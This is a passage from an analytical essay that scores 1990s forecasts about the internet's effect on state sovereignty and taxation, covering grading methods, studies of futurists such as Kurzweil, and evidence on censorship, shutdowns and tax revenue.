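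The splitting rule given above supports a score of 67%, because the claims about welfare, taxes and government all depended on whether states would lose their hold on online business, so they count as one. The baseline scores 100%, and without that comparison 67% would look like evidence of foresight. The passage was wrong only where it differed from the baseline, on the power of the state, which is the subject of the book.

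### Why a Brier score cannot be added afterwards

Researchers who study forecasting usually prefer the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applies it to prediction markets, for example. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for that forecast is

(p − o)²

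and the overall score is the average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

The squaring makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is q but states p. The score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

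The slope of this expression with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p equals q. If she exaggerates her confidence or understates it, her expected score gets worse. A hit rate doesn't discourage misreporting in this way, and a forecaster can raise it by predicting only things that are almost certain.

Davidson and Rees-Mogg gave no probabilities, so a grader who wants a Brier score has to invent them, and the result depends on how she reads "will". The cybereconomy passage has two hits and one miss. If she reads "will" as 95%, the miss scores 0.9025 and the passage averages 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. If she reads it as two-thirds, the passage averages 0.22, which is better.

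Something like this happened to Kahn and Wiener, whose 1967 forecasts were about 45% accurate overall. According to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser interpreted them as 90–95% confident and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters tended to be overconfident, but he thinks putting numbers on doubt was uncommon or discouraged at the time. He considers a 40–50% hit rate on interesting questions a fair achievement that the confident tone has obscured.

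Some researchers have proposed inferring probabilities from a forecaster's wording. Muehlhauser wants this tested more before he relies on it, and notes that people use words like "likely" for very different degrees of confidence. Even if wording could be translated perfectly into probabilities, the Brier score rewards honest probabilities only if forecasters know that someone will apply it. Muehlhauser found that many long-range forecasting exercises seem to have had no concrete plan to check the results, and people writing a bestseller in 1997 had more reason to be exciting than accurate.

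### Arb's study of three science fiction writers

Arb's study is the closest model for marking the twenty-four forecasts, because it used the same three marks on loosely worded prose. Karnofsky wanted people who had thought about the future but were not famous for being right about it, and chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Heinlein. Arb used only their non-fiction and collected about a third of it, in 475 files of essays, books and interviews. It searched these for predictions, and contractors helped mark them. The project took about eight weeks.

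Karnofsky's summary covers forecasts that looked at least thirty years ahead. He leaves out ambiguous results and near misses when he calculates a hit rate. Luu objects that a near miss is still a miss. The last column below shows the hit rate when the ambiguous results and near misses stay in the count.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous | Hit rate with them |
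|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also separately marked the forecasts that were purely about what technology would be able to do. By Karnofsky's method, Asimov was right on 73% of these, Clarke on 51% and Heinlein on 41%. On the remaining forecasts, which were about how technology would affect the economy or culture, their hit rates were 32%, 40% and 19%. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, but all three men predicted technology more accurately than its effects. Almost all of the 1990s forecasts about state power are of the second, harder kind.

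Arb's markers rated each forecast's difficulty instead of using a baseline. The scale ran from 1, for something generally known at the time, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. Among forecasts rated 4 or 5 that had clear results, Heinlein got 1 of 17 right and Clarke got 14 of 24. This scale is easier to apply than a baseline, but markers have to imagine what seemed obvious decades ago, which is difficult once they know what happened.

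Karnofsky concludes that the overall record "looks ... fine". Luu thinks he was too generous, partly because Arb itself described the predictions as usually very vague. Arb marked one passage about computers in professional sport as right, although it consisted mainly of questions. Luu accepts, though, that the three writers did much better than the professional futurists he graded, even when he counts the writers' near misses as misses.

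Arb offered to pay for corrections, and readers sent some in. Heinlein had predicted that a giant radar network run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb marked this right in its published data, apparently because of autopilots and an air force command post. A reader argued that Heinlein meant central control of every plane. Arb agreed to change the mark to ambiguous, though the reader still thought it should be wrong. Changing one mark has little effect on Heinlein's score, which is based on 67, but it could greatly change the score for a field with only six forecasts, as in the 1990s set.

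### The dispute over Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil is the most heavily graded futurist, and most of the graders used the same book.

| Grader | Forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% correct or "essentially correct" |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% correct or "essentially correct" |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
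| A separate group of volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
| Luu | 59 from several years | 7% correct |

Kurzweil's 86% is for the 147 forecasts in his essay, while Luu's 7% is for a list on Wikipedia. Luu used that list because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it when he repeated the 86% figure. Luu marked 4 of 59 forecasts as correct, and says that including some arguable cases could make it 7 of 62, or 11%. The list covers other dates and leaves out some well-known forecasts, so Luu's figure is a fair answer to Diamandis but a poor estimate of how Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 turned out.

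The two groups of volunteers are better evidence on that, since they marked the same 172 statements and had no commercial interest in the result. The shares they judged true differed by 12 percentage points, which gives some idea of how much the choice of graders matters. But both shares were far below Kurzweil's own figure. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at assessing himself.

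Kurzweil complains that critics pick out his few failures, which is fair of those who discussed only seven or eight forecasts. But he marks his own forecasts generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counts music players pinned to blouses and phones carried in shirt pockets as fulfilling this. Rennie makes a similar objection to Kurzweil's 2005 statement that computers would "disappear" by 2010. The statement is true if it only meant that people would have smartphones and other small devices, but then it is trivial, because such products were already on sale when he made it.

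Kurzweil did worse on his forecasts for 2019. Armstrong again asked volunteers to mark them on a five-point scale from true to false, and Karnofsky reports that 52% of the verdicts were "false". Luu objects to adding up individual verdicts, because the volunteers had not all marked the same statements. He says that if the marks are averaged for each statement instead, only 3 of the 105 are "true". But averaging also reduces the share rated "false", to 32 statements, or 30%. A few dissenters are enough to move a statement away from either end of the scale, so the average partly measures disagreement among the volunteers.

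Luu adds that the forecasts he marked correct were mostly dull. One was that cochlear implants would be widely used in 2019, but their use had been rising steadily all along. Kurzweil is known for expecting change to accelerate, and forecasts that could also have been made by extending a steady trend do little to support that view.

### Language models as graders

Grading by hand is slow, and in the past few years people have tried using language models to do it. Jonny Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, gave models from OpenAI a newspaper article by Asimov and asked them to extract the predictions and mark them 2, 1 or 0. Arb had found 14 predictions in the article and the model found 15. Ten predictions were on both lists, and seven of those got the same mark.

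Agreement on seven out of ten doesn't tell us much because the sample is so small. If the ten were a random sample, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions a few times to bring the marks closer to Arb's, so the two sets were not independent. His more useful finding may be that a model can split the same article into a different number of predictions on each run. GPT-4o found from 6 to 17, and o1, a stronger model, found from 12 to 17. Both models are old now, but the same difficulty led to counts of 108, 147 and 172 for Kurzweil's forecasts.

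Later trials have been much larger. In *HN Time Capsule* (Karpathy, 2025), GPT-5.1 reviewed 930 discussions from December 2015 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and graded the users on how well they had foreseen the next ten years. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes the project in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*. It cost about $60, or six cents a discussion. At that price, a model could mark every entry in the Elon database of early internet predictions, including the thousands that nobody quotes.

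The best evidence on accuracy comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), in which an automated system resolved 1,499 forecasting questions. An expert forecaster checked a random sample of 100 and found that the system had got 4 wrong. But the researchers had generated the questions with outcomes and acceptable sources specified in advance, so the system did not have to work out what "cybergovernment" means or whether three sentences make one claim. Its low error rate suggests that looking up outcomes is easier than turning a forecast into claims.

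The expert needed 13 minutes per question, even with AI to help. At that speed one person could check a hundred claims in about 22 hours, so there is little need for a model to save labour on the twenty-four forecasts. A model would be more useful as the second marker. But its training data probably includes much praise and abuse of *The Sovereign Individual*, and it may recognise the book from a single sentence even if the grader removes the authors' names.

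## Forecasts about sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority to make and enforce law within its borders, according to the dictionary definition that the banker Walter Wriston used. Hardly anyone in the 1990s doubted that governments could keep making laws about the internet. People disagreed about whether anyone would have to obey those laws, and whether large states would survive if people stopped obeying them.

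Only one of the six forecasts has a date, so the marks for the other five describe how things stood at the end of 2025. David Johnson and David Post's forecast that territorial law could not govern the network is not one of the twenty-four being counted, but it gets a mark here because it supplies the legal reasoning that Barlow left out.

### Forecasts that states would lose control

Wriston (1992), in *The Twilight of Sovereignty*, wrote that the state's power to act alone was "rapidly being attenuated". His best evidence came from currency markets. Traders in dozens of countries see a finance minister's announcement at the same moment and buy or sell his country's currency in response. If they think the currency is overpriced, the central bank can support it only while its reserves last. Wriston thought that all such intervention would end in "expensive failure" and that no country could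 opt out. He made similar arguments about news, which satellites could broadcast over any frontier, and about industry, because officials can measure a steel mill's output more easily than a chip designer's. But he did not expect the nation-state to disappear, and he predicted that more countries would form. The test of his forecast is whether governments lost control over the price of their currencies and the information crossing their borders.

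Barlow's *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) went much further. He wrote it on the day the US president signed a law against indecency online, and told governments that they had no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". He argued that nobody can coerce people's online identities because they have no bodies. He wrote that China, Germany, France, Russia, Singapore, Italy and the United States were putting up "guard posts" at the edge of cyberspace, and predicted that these would fail once the network was everywhere. A grader can check whether those seven countries can still enforce their rules now that most people are online.

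Barlow also conceded that people would go on consenting to governments' "rule over our bodies". Internet users are usually within some government's physical reach, so this concession undermined most of his argument. *The Demise of Sovereignty*, an essay written soon after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, made a similar argument, that Beijing could no longer limit the ideas that reached its people.

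Johnson and Post (1996) predicted in *Law And Borders* that government efforts to stop network traffic at the border were "likely to prove futile", at least in countries that wanted to take part in world trade. There was too much traffic, and a determined user could make his connection appear to come from somewhere else. The paper also raised legal problems with applying national laws online. A network address does not reveal where a computer is, so two people doing business may not know which country's law applies to them. And if Minnesota can apply its gambling law to every foreign site that its residents can open, Singapore and Iraq can apply their laws to American companies, and every web page falls under every country's law. Johnson and Post thought governments should mostly leave the rules to users and to "sysops", the people who ran online services.

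In *The Sovereign Individual*, Davidson and Rees-Mogg based their forecasts on the theory that large states had grown up because organising force on a large scale gave them an advantage. Once people could keep their wealth in cyberspace, where force cannot reach it, that advantage would shrink and small jurisdictions would do better than large ones. They predicted that microprocessing would "subvert and destroy" the nation-state and leave "fragmented, overlapping sovereignties", and compared the change to gunpowder's effect on the power of the medieval Church. They expected governments to fight back, sometimes with covert violence, but thought this would achieve little.

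Rhodes quotes the dated version of this forecast, that by 2025 "it will be evident that you cannot make a superstate work". He takes the superstates to be China, the United States and the European Union. The dated and undated statements are scored as one claim, based on whether large states broke up.

Their other forecast about sovereignty is that governments would have to treat their populations "more like customers". Anyone with a portable computer and a satellite link could work from anywhere, so a government that charged too much would drive away the people it most wanted to keep. The indicator is whether governments compete for residents, and how many residents they compete for.

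### Forecasts that states would adapt

Replying to Johnson and Post, Goldsmith (1998) argued in *Against Cyberanarchy* that Tobago could pass a law binding the whole world but could enforce it only against people who are in Tobago, who have assets there, or whom another country will extradite or collect from on its behalf. Most foreign websites are therefore out of a state's reach. But their pages get to local readers through local companies and machines, and a state can "regulate people and equipment in its territory". It can punish readers, make internet providers screen what they carry, set rules for hardware and software, or stop banks from handling payments to the site.

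Goldsmith accepted that people would evade all of these measures. He pointed out that fifteen-year-olds get into bars with fake IDs, yet nobody concludes that age limits are useless. For him, a rule works if it makes an activity difficult or expensive enough to bring it under "acceptable control". This standard is loose because he left open what counts as acceptable. A firmer test is whether companies that do not want to comply end up complying.

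Keohane and Nye, in *Power and Interdependence in the Information Age* (1998), reasoned from earlier forecasts that had failed. In 1910 the writer Norman Angell argued that trade had made war irrational and looked forward to its disappearance. In the 1970s others thought that multinational companies and jet travel were eclipsing the territorial state. Keohane and Nye thought these forecasters were right about the direction of change but moved too quickly from technology to politics, without asking how those in power would respond. Information flows through "political space that is already occupied", they wrote, and states would "continue to structure politics". This is close to a forecast of no change. Their riskier forecast was that governments wanting rapid development would have to lower some of their barriers to information.

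### How governments regained control

The first important case came before most of the forecasts. In December 1995 the Bavarian justice ministry threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an American online service with staff and servers in Germany, over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not block the groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them for its customers everywhere. Sceptics of regulation cited the case to show how absurd national laws become online. Goldsmith emphasised that CompuServe then began looking for a way to filter by country, that prosecutors charged one of its executives over its failure to do so, and that the German parliament made providers liable if they knew about illegal material and did not take reasonable steps to block it.

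A French case against Yahoo in 2000 tested whether filtering by country was possible. An anti-racism group and a Jewish students' union sued in Paris because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia for sale on Yahoo's American auction site, which broke French law. Yahoo said it could not tell which visitors were French, although it was already showing French visitors advertisements in French. The judge appointed three experts, including Vint Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols. They estimated that Yahoo could recognise about 70% of French users from their network addresses, and about 90% if it also asked visitors where they were. In November the judge gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (then about $13,000) a day.

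In January 2001 Yahoo banned most Nazi items from its auctions worldwide, but said the French judgment had not prompted the ban. It also sued in California, where a judge ruled that the First Amendment barred American courts from enforcing the French order. An appeals court dismissed Yahoo's suit in 2006, and the French groups never collected the fine. The case is therefore weaker evidence of French power than its fame suggests. It did refute the claim that websites cannot determine where their visitors are, which was the basis for much of Johnson and Post's argument. Goldsmith and Tim Wu later retold the case in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), which the law professor Orin Kerr (2007) called a "countermanifesto" against the internet enthusiasts of the 1990s.

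Governments later used the other methods on Goldsmith's list. In 2006 the US Congress passed a law requiring banks and card companies to block payments to foreign gambling sites. PartyGaming, a large online poker company based in Gibraltar, stopped taking American customers' money as soon as the president signed it. In 2011 an English court ordered BT, the country's largest internet provider, to block a site that indexed pirated films, and orders against other piracy sites followed. Some governments use such powers much more freely. Bianet's *Türkiye internet özgürlüğünde Avrupa’nın son sırasında* (2026) highlights site blocks and content-removal orders in its account of Turkey's poor rating for internet freedom.

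China built the most thorough system. State-owned carriers run the few gateways through which international traffic enters the country. Equipment there drops traffic to banned addresses, gives false answers when a computer looks up a banned site, and breaks connections when it detects forbidden words. Domestic platforms have to remove content the authorities dislike or risk losing their licences. Keohane and Nye thought in 1998 that China could still limit access partly because it had relatively few users to monitor. China now has more than a billion users and tighter controls than it had then.

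Many Chinese users get past the filters with a virtual private network, or VPN, which sends encrypted traffic through a computer abroad so that the user appears to be there. Johnson and Post described roughly this method in 1996. They wrongly expected it to defeat the barrier, because most people will not go to much trouble to read a foreign website. Governments can also make VPNs harder to get, as China did in 2017 when it had Apple remove VPN apps from its Chinese app store.

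A state that has no equipment to seize can pass a data localisation law, which makes companies store information about the country's residents on computers inside its borders, where police and courts can get at it. Russia has had such a law since 2015, and in 2016 it blocked the networking site LinkedIn for not complying. Apple complied with China's version, handing the storage of Chinese customers' iCloud data in 2018 to a company owned by a provincial government.

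Brazil used several of these methods at once in August 2024. X, formerly Twitter, had refused to suspend certain users' accounts and closed its Brazilian office. A supreme court judge ordered internet providers to block X and threatened to fine anyone who reached it through a VPN. The judge also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that X's owner, Elon Musk, controlled. Within six weeks X had blocked the users' accounts, appointed a legal representative and paid its fines.

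The crudest way for a state to control the internet is to shut it off. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from the previous record of 304 in 2024. The count includes blocks on single platforms as well as full blackouts. Only 28 countries had shutdowns in 2016, according to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*. Better reporting may explain part of the increase, since the coalition that documents shutdowns has grown from about 70 organisations to more than 366 since then.

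Shutdowns show that whoever controls the cables and masts can cut people off, but they are not always a sign of a strong state. Myanmar, where the army is fighting a civil war, had 95 of the 313 shutdowns, and 18 of the 313 came from outside the territory they affected. Satellites have weakened this control less than Wriston or Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected. Rosson and Anthonio found 14 cases in 2025 in which somebody cut satellite internet access, up from four the year before. The methods include jamming signals and seizing terminals.

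*Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest yearly survey by the American organisation Freedom House, found that internet freedom had declined for the sixteenth year in a row. Between June 2025 and May 2026, conditions got worse in 16 of 38 countries and better in 8. In Kyrgyzstan, for instance, the president ordered every internet provider to send its international traffic through a single state-run company. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that only 9.1% of the world's internet users live in countries that the survey rates as free. The true share is probably higher, because Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 countries this year. The ratings also measure how much governments restrict people, not how much they could. A very bad rating shows that a state has a good deal of power,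 but a good rating is little evidence either way. Estonia, for example, has the best rating because its government chooses not to interfere.

The longest national shutdown that Freedom House has recorded began in Iran in February 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked the country, and lasted about 88 days. Iran's rating fell from 13 to 9 out of 100, according to Radio Farda's *فریدام هاوس* (2026). By May, Vesteinsson reports, Iranians could buy access to the global internet at five times the normal price if they agreed to surveillance. In September 2025, Russia listed approved services that providers should keep running during shutdowns. These measures are partial counterexamples to Johnson and Post's view that a government had to choose between banning the network and trying to rule all of it. Iran's shutdown came too late to affect the forecasts' scores.

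### Marking the forecasts about enforcement

Barlow scores 0. All seven countries he named still enforce laws online, and China and Russia restrict the internet much more than they did in 1996. The American law that provoked him largely failed, but only because the Supreme Court struck down its main provisions the next year, so Americans kept their freedom to swear online because one branch of their government overruled the others. Twenty years after Barlow's forecast, Quartz's *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace* found that his line about enforcement sounded hollow.

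Johnson and Post also get 0. They allowed that some countries might give up world trade to control the network, but China became the world's largest exporter while filtering it. The same fact counts against Keohane and Nye's riskier prediction. China did publish more economic information as it opened to foreign investors, but it grew rich without letting its citizens read what they liked. Keohane and Nye's main forecast, that states would continue to structure politics, gets 2.

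Goldsmith gets 2 because CompuServe, PartyGaming and X all gave in to the kind of pressure he described. But in 1998 he was partly describing what Germany, China and Singapore already did, so a forecaster who simply expected the trend to continue would also have been right. Even when companies comply, people may not change their behavior. Australia banned under-16s from social media in December 2025, and by March platforms had removed around 5 million accounts. Yet in one early survey that Vesteinsson cites, 85% of children under 16 said they were still using social media. Goldsmith would presumably call this regulation imperfect, but if the figure stays near 85%, it would be more accurate to call it ineffective.

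Wriston gets 1. Within months of his book's publication, currency traders forced Britain to abandon the exchange rate it had promised to defend, as his theory implied. But Hong Kong has kept its currency tied to the US dollar since 1983, and China has managed its own by restricting the movement of capital, so countries could opt out, contrary to his forecast. His argument about information fails for the same reason as Barlow's. Even the chip designer has turned out to be easier to regulate than he thought, because advanced chips come from a few enormous factories. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022.

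### The number of states

The United Nations had 185 members in 1997 and has 193 now. Five of the eight additions, including Switzerland, were already independent in 1997 but had not yet joined. The other three, Timor-Leste, Montenegro and South Sudan, are new states. About half the world's governments recognize Kosovo, which declared independence in 2008, but it has no UN seat.

Microprocessing had little to do with these independence movements. Timor-Leste and South Sudan voted for independence after decades of conflict, and Montenegro left its union with Serbia after a referendum. Other attempts failed. Scotland voted against independence in 2014. In 2017, Spain ordered internet providers to block the websites for Catalonia's referendum, then dismissed the regional government after the vote. Iraqi Kurdistan voted overwhelmingly to leave Iraq the same year, and Iraqi troops responded by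 retaking disputed territory from the Kurds.

The forecast looked more reasonable in 1997 than it does now. UN membership had risen from 159 in 1989 to 185 in 1994, largely because the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Davidson and Rees-Mogg also pointed out that fourteen empires had disappeared in the twentieth century. Extrapolating from those five years of UN growth would have given well over 300 states by 2025, which is much further from the actual number than a forecast of no change.

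China, the United States and the European Union have all survived. The EU lost Britain in 2020, but it has 27 members, up from 15 in 1997. Rhodes notes the irony that Brexit's supporters, including Rees-Mogg's son Jacob, won by appealing to the nation-state. The forecast gets 0, but would get half credit for lateness if it came true by 2032.

Rhodes thinks the book went wrong because its authors saw the state as a protection racket and could not separate what was likely from what they wanted. That would explain why they gave so little weight to national loyalty, which Keohane and Nye raise near the start of their argument. The economist Glen Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier urged readers to resist the book. Their warning still applies despite a mark of 0, because the book's admirers may act on it even if its forecasts were wrong.

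### Competition for residents

Small jurisdictions sell residence and citizenship, as Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected. They wrote that enclaves would find it easier than continents to offer terms that attract able people and their capital. St Kitts and Nevis has sold citizenship since 1984, before the book was published, and several other Caribbean states have since started selling it too. Greece and the United Arab Emirates give residence permits to investors. Since 2014 Estonia has let foreigners run an Estonian company online without living there.

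But Davidson and Rees-Mogg wrote about whole populations, and very few people can choose a government as a customer chooses a shop. About 3.7% of the world's people lived outside the country of their birth in 2024, compared with 2.9% in 1990, and most of them needed a government's permission to enter. Larger powers can also stop a government from selling citizenship. Malta sold citizenship, which included the right to live anywhere in the EU, until the EU's highest court ruled against the scheme in 2025. The forecast gets 1 because it is true of some governments and some rich people, but not of whole populations.

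| Forecast | Mark | Direction | Size | Date | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wriston: less freedom of action | 1 | Right | Too large | None given | Partly right |
| Barlow: no enforcement online | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | None given | Wrong |
| Davidson and Rees-Mogg: very large states fail | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Davidson and Rees-Mogg: competition for residents | 1 | Right | Too large | None given | Partly right |
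| Goldsmith: control through local people and companies | 2 | Right | None given | None given | Right |
| Keohane and Nye: states still structure politics | 2 | Right | None given | None given | Right |

Two of the six forecasts were correct. Neither did better than its baseline, although Goldsmith also explained how states would keep control, an explanation that a forecast of "no change" does not include.

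### Platforms and offenders abroad

The scores understate how well the losing side's forecasts fit two developments since the 1990s. First, private companies now make and enforce rules for billions of people. Facebook has more than three billion users and decides what they may post. In January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump's accounts while he was still US president.

Johnson and Post partly foresaw rule by companies. They predicted that new rules would emerge in many separate online spaces, with passwords, fees and software marking the borders between them, and that claim deserves a 2. But they imagined users and system operators making the rules together, whereas Facebook's users have almost no say. Barlow expected order to come from ethics and enlightened self-interest, so his forecast does not cover rule by companies. Goldsmith also foresaw gatekeepers who would exclude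 people for breaking private rules, and added that the gatekeepers would remain subject to laws that nobody can contract out of. The EU enforces such laws against platforms, and fined X €120 million in December 2025.

Enforcement across borders also often fails. In 2017 an American court awarded the publisher Elsevier $15 million against Sci-Hub, a site that gives away scientific papers, but its founder lives beyond the court's reach and the site stayed up. In October 2025 the British regulator Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000, and 4chan refused to pay. Goldsmith argued that online disputes need no special treatment, a view that Post (2002), in a reply to him, called "unexceptionalism". The weak point of that view is scale, because courts can cope with an occasional foreign defendant but cannot pursue every foreign site that breaks a local law.

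Goldsmith's article covers these failures, since he said that a state usually cannot punish people who have neither presence nor assets in its territory. These failures are also the best evidence for Barlow's declaration. A site with no staff or money in a country, and no need for customers there, can often ignore its courts. Barlow would have been largely right if he had limited his claim to such sites, but he made it about everyone online.

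## Forecasts about taxation and money

Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected large states to run out of money and fail. They wrote that the nation-state would "starve to death as its tax revenues decline". Governments publish their tax receipts every year, so this is one of the easier parts of the book to check.

The original table's six forecasts about taxation and money count towards the total of twenty-four. This section also scores four other statements, which are not included in the total. Two are steps in the book's argument: that encryption would hide transactions from tax collectors, and that cyberspace would have the world's largest economy by the 2010s. The other two are official forecasts, from a US Treasury paper on electronic commerce (1996) and an OECD report on harmful tax competition (1998).

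### How states were supposed to lose their revenue

The argument starts from the claim that people who can work from anywhere need not live in a high-tax country and can also hide what they earn. Davidson and Rees-Mogg thought that encrypted online transactions would "soon be almost impossible for tax collectors to capture". Cyberspace, which they called "Bermuda in the sky with diamonds", would then make all savings in effect offshore, wherever their owner lived.

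Davidson and Rees-Mogg argued that governments competing for rich people could charge them no more than public services were worth to them. They expected large-scale redistribution to collapse, because taxes that also fund other people's pensions would exceed that limit. They predicted that "taxing capacity" would fall by 50 to 70%.

A government short of revenue can also print money, which works like a tax because it reduces the value of the money people already hold. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected private "cybermoney" to end this, since the rich would hold it instead and only the poor would suffer from inflation. They compared the state to a farmer milking cows, and warned that "soon, the cows will have wings". They even expected desperate governments to hold rich people to ransom.

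### Tax capacity and tax collected

Tax capacity is how much revenue a state could raise, which may be far more than it chooses to raise. In the United States, personal income tax revenue fell from 11.9% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) in 2000 to 8.1% in 2010, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2024* (2024). It fell because Congress had cut tax rates and a deep recession had reduced incomes, while the tax office could still collect the money. By 2022 the figure was back up to 12.1%, so a believer in the book who took the fall as the start of the collapse would have been wrong.

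High revenue is stronger evidence about capacity than falling revenue, because no state can collect more than it is able to.

The average tax revenue of OECD countries has risen by about one percentage point of GDP since the book came out in 1997. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) puts it at 34.1% of GDP in 2024, the highest on record. On the same basis, the average was 33.0% in 1999, a record at the time, so it can't have been higher in 1997. The OECD (2018) also gives 33.0% for 1995. An older edition, *Tax levels and tax structures, 1965-2003*, gives 36.3% for 1997, but that figure isn't comparable, because eight countries have joined since, most of them with lower taxes, and many countries have revised their GDP upwards.

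These figures are hard to reconcile with the forecast. If governments' capacity to tax had fallen by half since 1997, the average government would have needed the capacity to collect at least 68% of GDP then in order to collect 34.1% today (34.1 ÷ 0.5). If capacity had fallen by 70%, it would have needed 114%, more than the whole economy. Sweden had the highest taxes of any OECD country in 1997, at 51.7% of GDP. Some governments may have lost capacity they were not using, but far less than half of their total capacity.

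If tax revenue itself had fallen by half, the average OECD country would now collect about the same share of GDP as the average African country, which collected 16.1% in 2023, according to the OECD's *Income taxes boosted Asia-Pacific tax revenues in 2024* (2026). No OECD country has come close to that. Ireland had the largest fall between 2000 and 2024, from 30.8% to 21.7% of GDP, mostly because multinational companies inflated its GDP by moving valuable assets there. Tax revenue has risen as a share of GDP in Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain.

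| OECD average, % of GDP | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All taxes | 30.8 | 32.9 | 31.5 | 33.7 |
| Personal income tax | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Tax on company profits | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Social security contributions | 7.1 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Property taxes | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Value added tax | 5.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.8 |

Davidson and Rees-Mogg mainly expected the rich to escape taxation, and averages could hide that. In the United States, the top 1% of earners paid about a third of federal income tax in 1997 and about 40% in 2022. This shows that the government can still tax them, but not that it taxes them more heavily than before, because their share of income also rose. Billionaires do pay very little tax relative to their wealth, mainly because most countries tax a gain only when the owner sells. Someone who keeps her shares and borrows against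 them owes no tax on the gain. She can do this openly and legally, without encryption or a foreign address.

The forecast that states would lose the ability to tax mobile high earners scores 0. So does the forecast that welfare states would collapse as revenue fell. Governments in OECD countries spend about a fifth of GDP on pensions, health care and other social programmes, a larger share than in the late 1990s. Many have trouble paying for these programmes, mainly because their populations are ageing.

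### Why encryption did not hide income

Some people do work from abroad, and governments do compete for companies and rich residents, but the book's argument failed most clearly in predicting that encryption would hide income. Encryption hides a message only from outsiders. The payer and the recipient both know about the payment, and a government can order either of them to report it. Browsers now encrypt nearly every online purchase, as the book led readers to expect, and shops still pay tax on their sales.

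The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates that Americans fail to declare about 1% of income when the payer reports it and withholds tax, as employers do with wages. They fail to declare about 55% of income that nobody else reports, such as a tradesman's cash takings. Hiding income therefore depends mainly on whether someone else reports it, and a computer makes little difference to either a tradesman paid in cash or a programmer on a salary.

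Davidson and Rees-Mogg predicted that income tax would become "uncollectable". Taxes on labour instead drove revenue to a record in 2024 (OECD, 2025), and *Labour taxes leading a boost in public revenues, OECD finds* (Partis, 2025) reports that personal income tax accounted for almost half of the revenue growth of the past decade. The United States introduced tax withholding by employers during the Second World War, and withholding now brings in a large part of the revenue of most rich countries. Personal income tax, social security contributions and payroll taxes make up about half of all revenue on average in the OECD. This dependence on labour taxes makes governments more vulnerable to AI that replaces workers than to encryption.

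Computers made reporting income cheaper. Denmark and several other countries now send people tax returns that are already filled in, much as the IRS manager in Steven Levy's 1994 article had hoped to do. Since 2023, platforms such as Airbnb and eBay, which might have helped people escape tax, have had to tell tax offices in the European Union what their sellers earn. A landlord who once took cash from holidaymakers now takes bookings through a platform that records each one.

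The same thing happened offshore, although it took longer. In the 1990s a Swiss bank could refuse to tell a foreign tax office about its customers. In 2009 UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, admitted helping Americans evade tax and agreed to pay $780 million. The next year Congress gave foreign banks a choice between reporting their American customers and losing 30% of many payments from the United States. Most banks chose to report. Other governments then wanted the same information, and in 2014 the OECD published a common standard for sharing it. Banks report foreign customers' balances and income to the local tax office, which passes them to the customers' home countries every year. More than 100 jurisdictions now take part, including Switzerland and Bermuda. In 2023 they exchanged details of about 134 million accounts holding some €12 trillion.

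Offshore wealth has not shrunk relative to the world economy, but a smaller share of it seems to escape tax. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated that households held about $12 trillion in financial wealth offshore in 2022. That was roughly 12% of world GDP, and the figure had been around a tenth for years. The Observatory thinks that owners hid most of this wealth from their tax offices before countries began exchanging account information, and that they now hide about a quarter. That estimate is uncertain because nobody can count hidden money directly. The standard for these exchanges also has gaps. It doesn't cover houses or works of art, and the United States has not joined it and sends other countries much less information than it receives.

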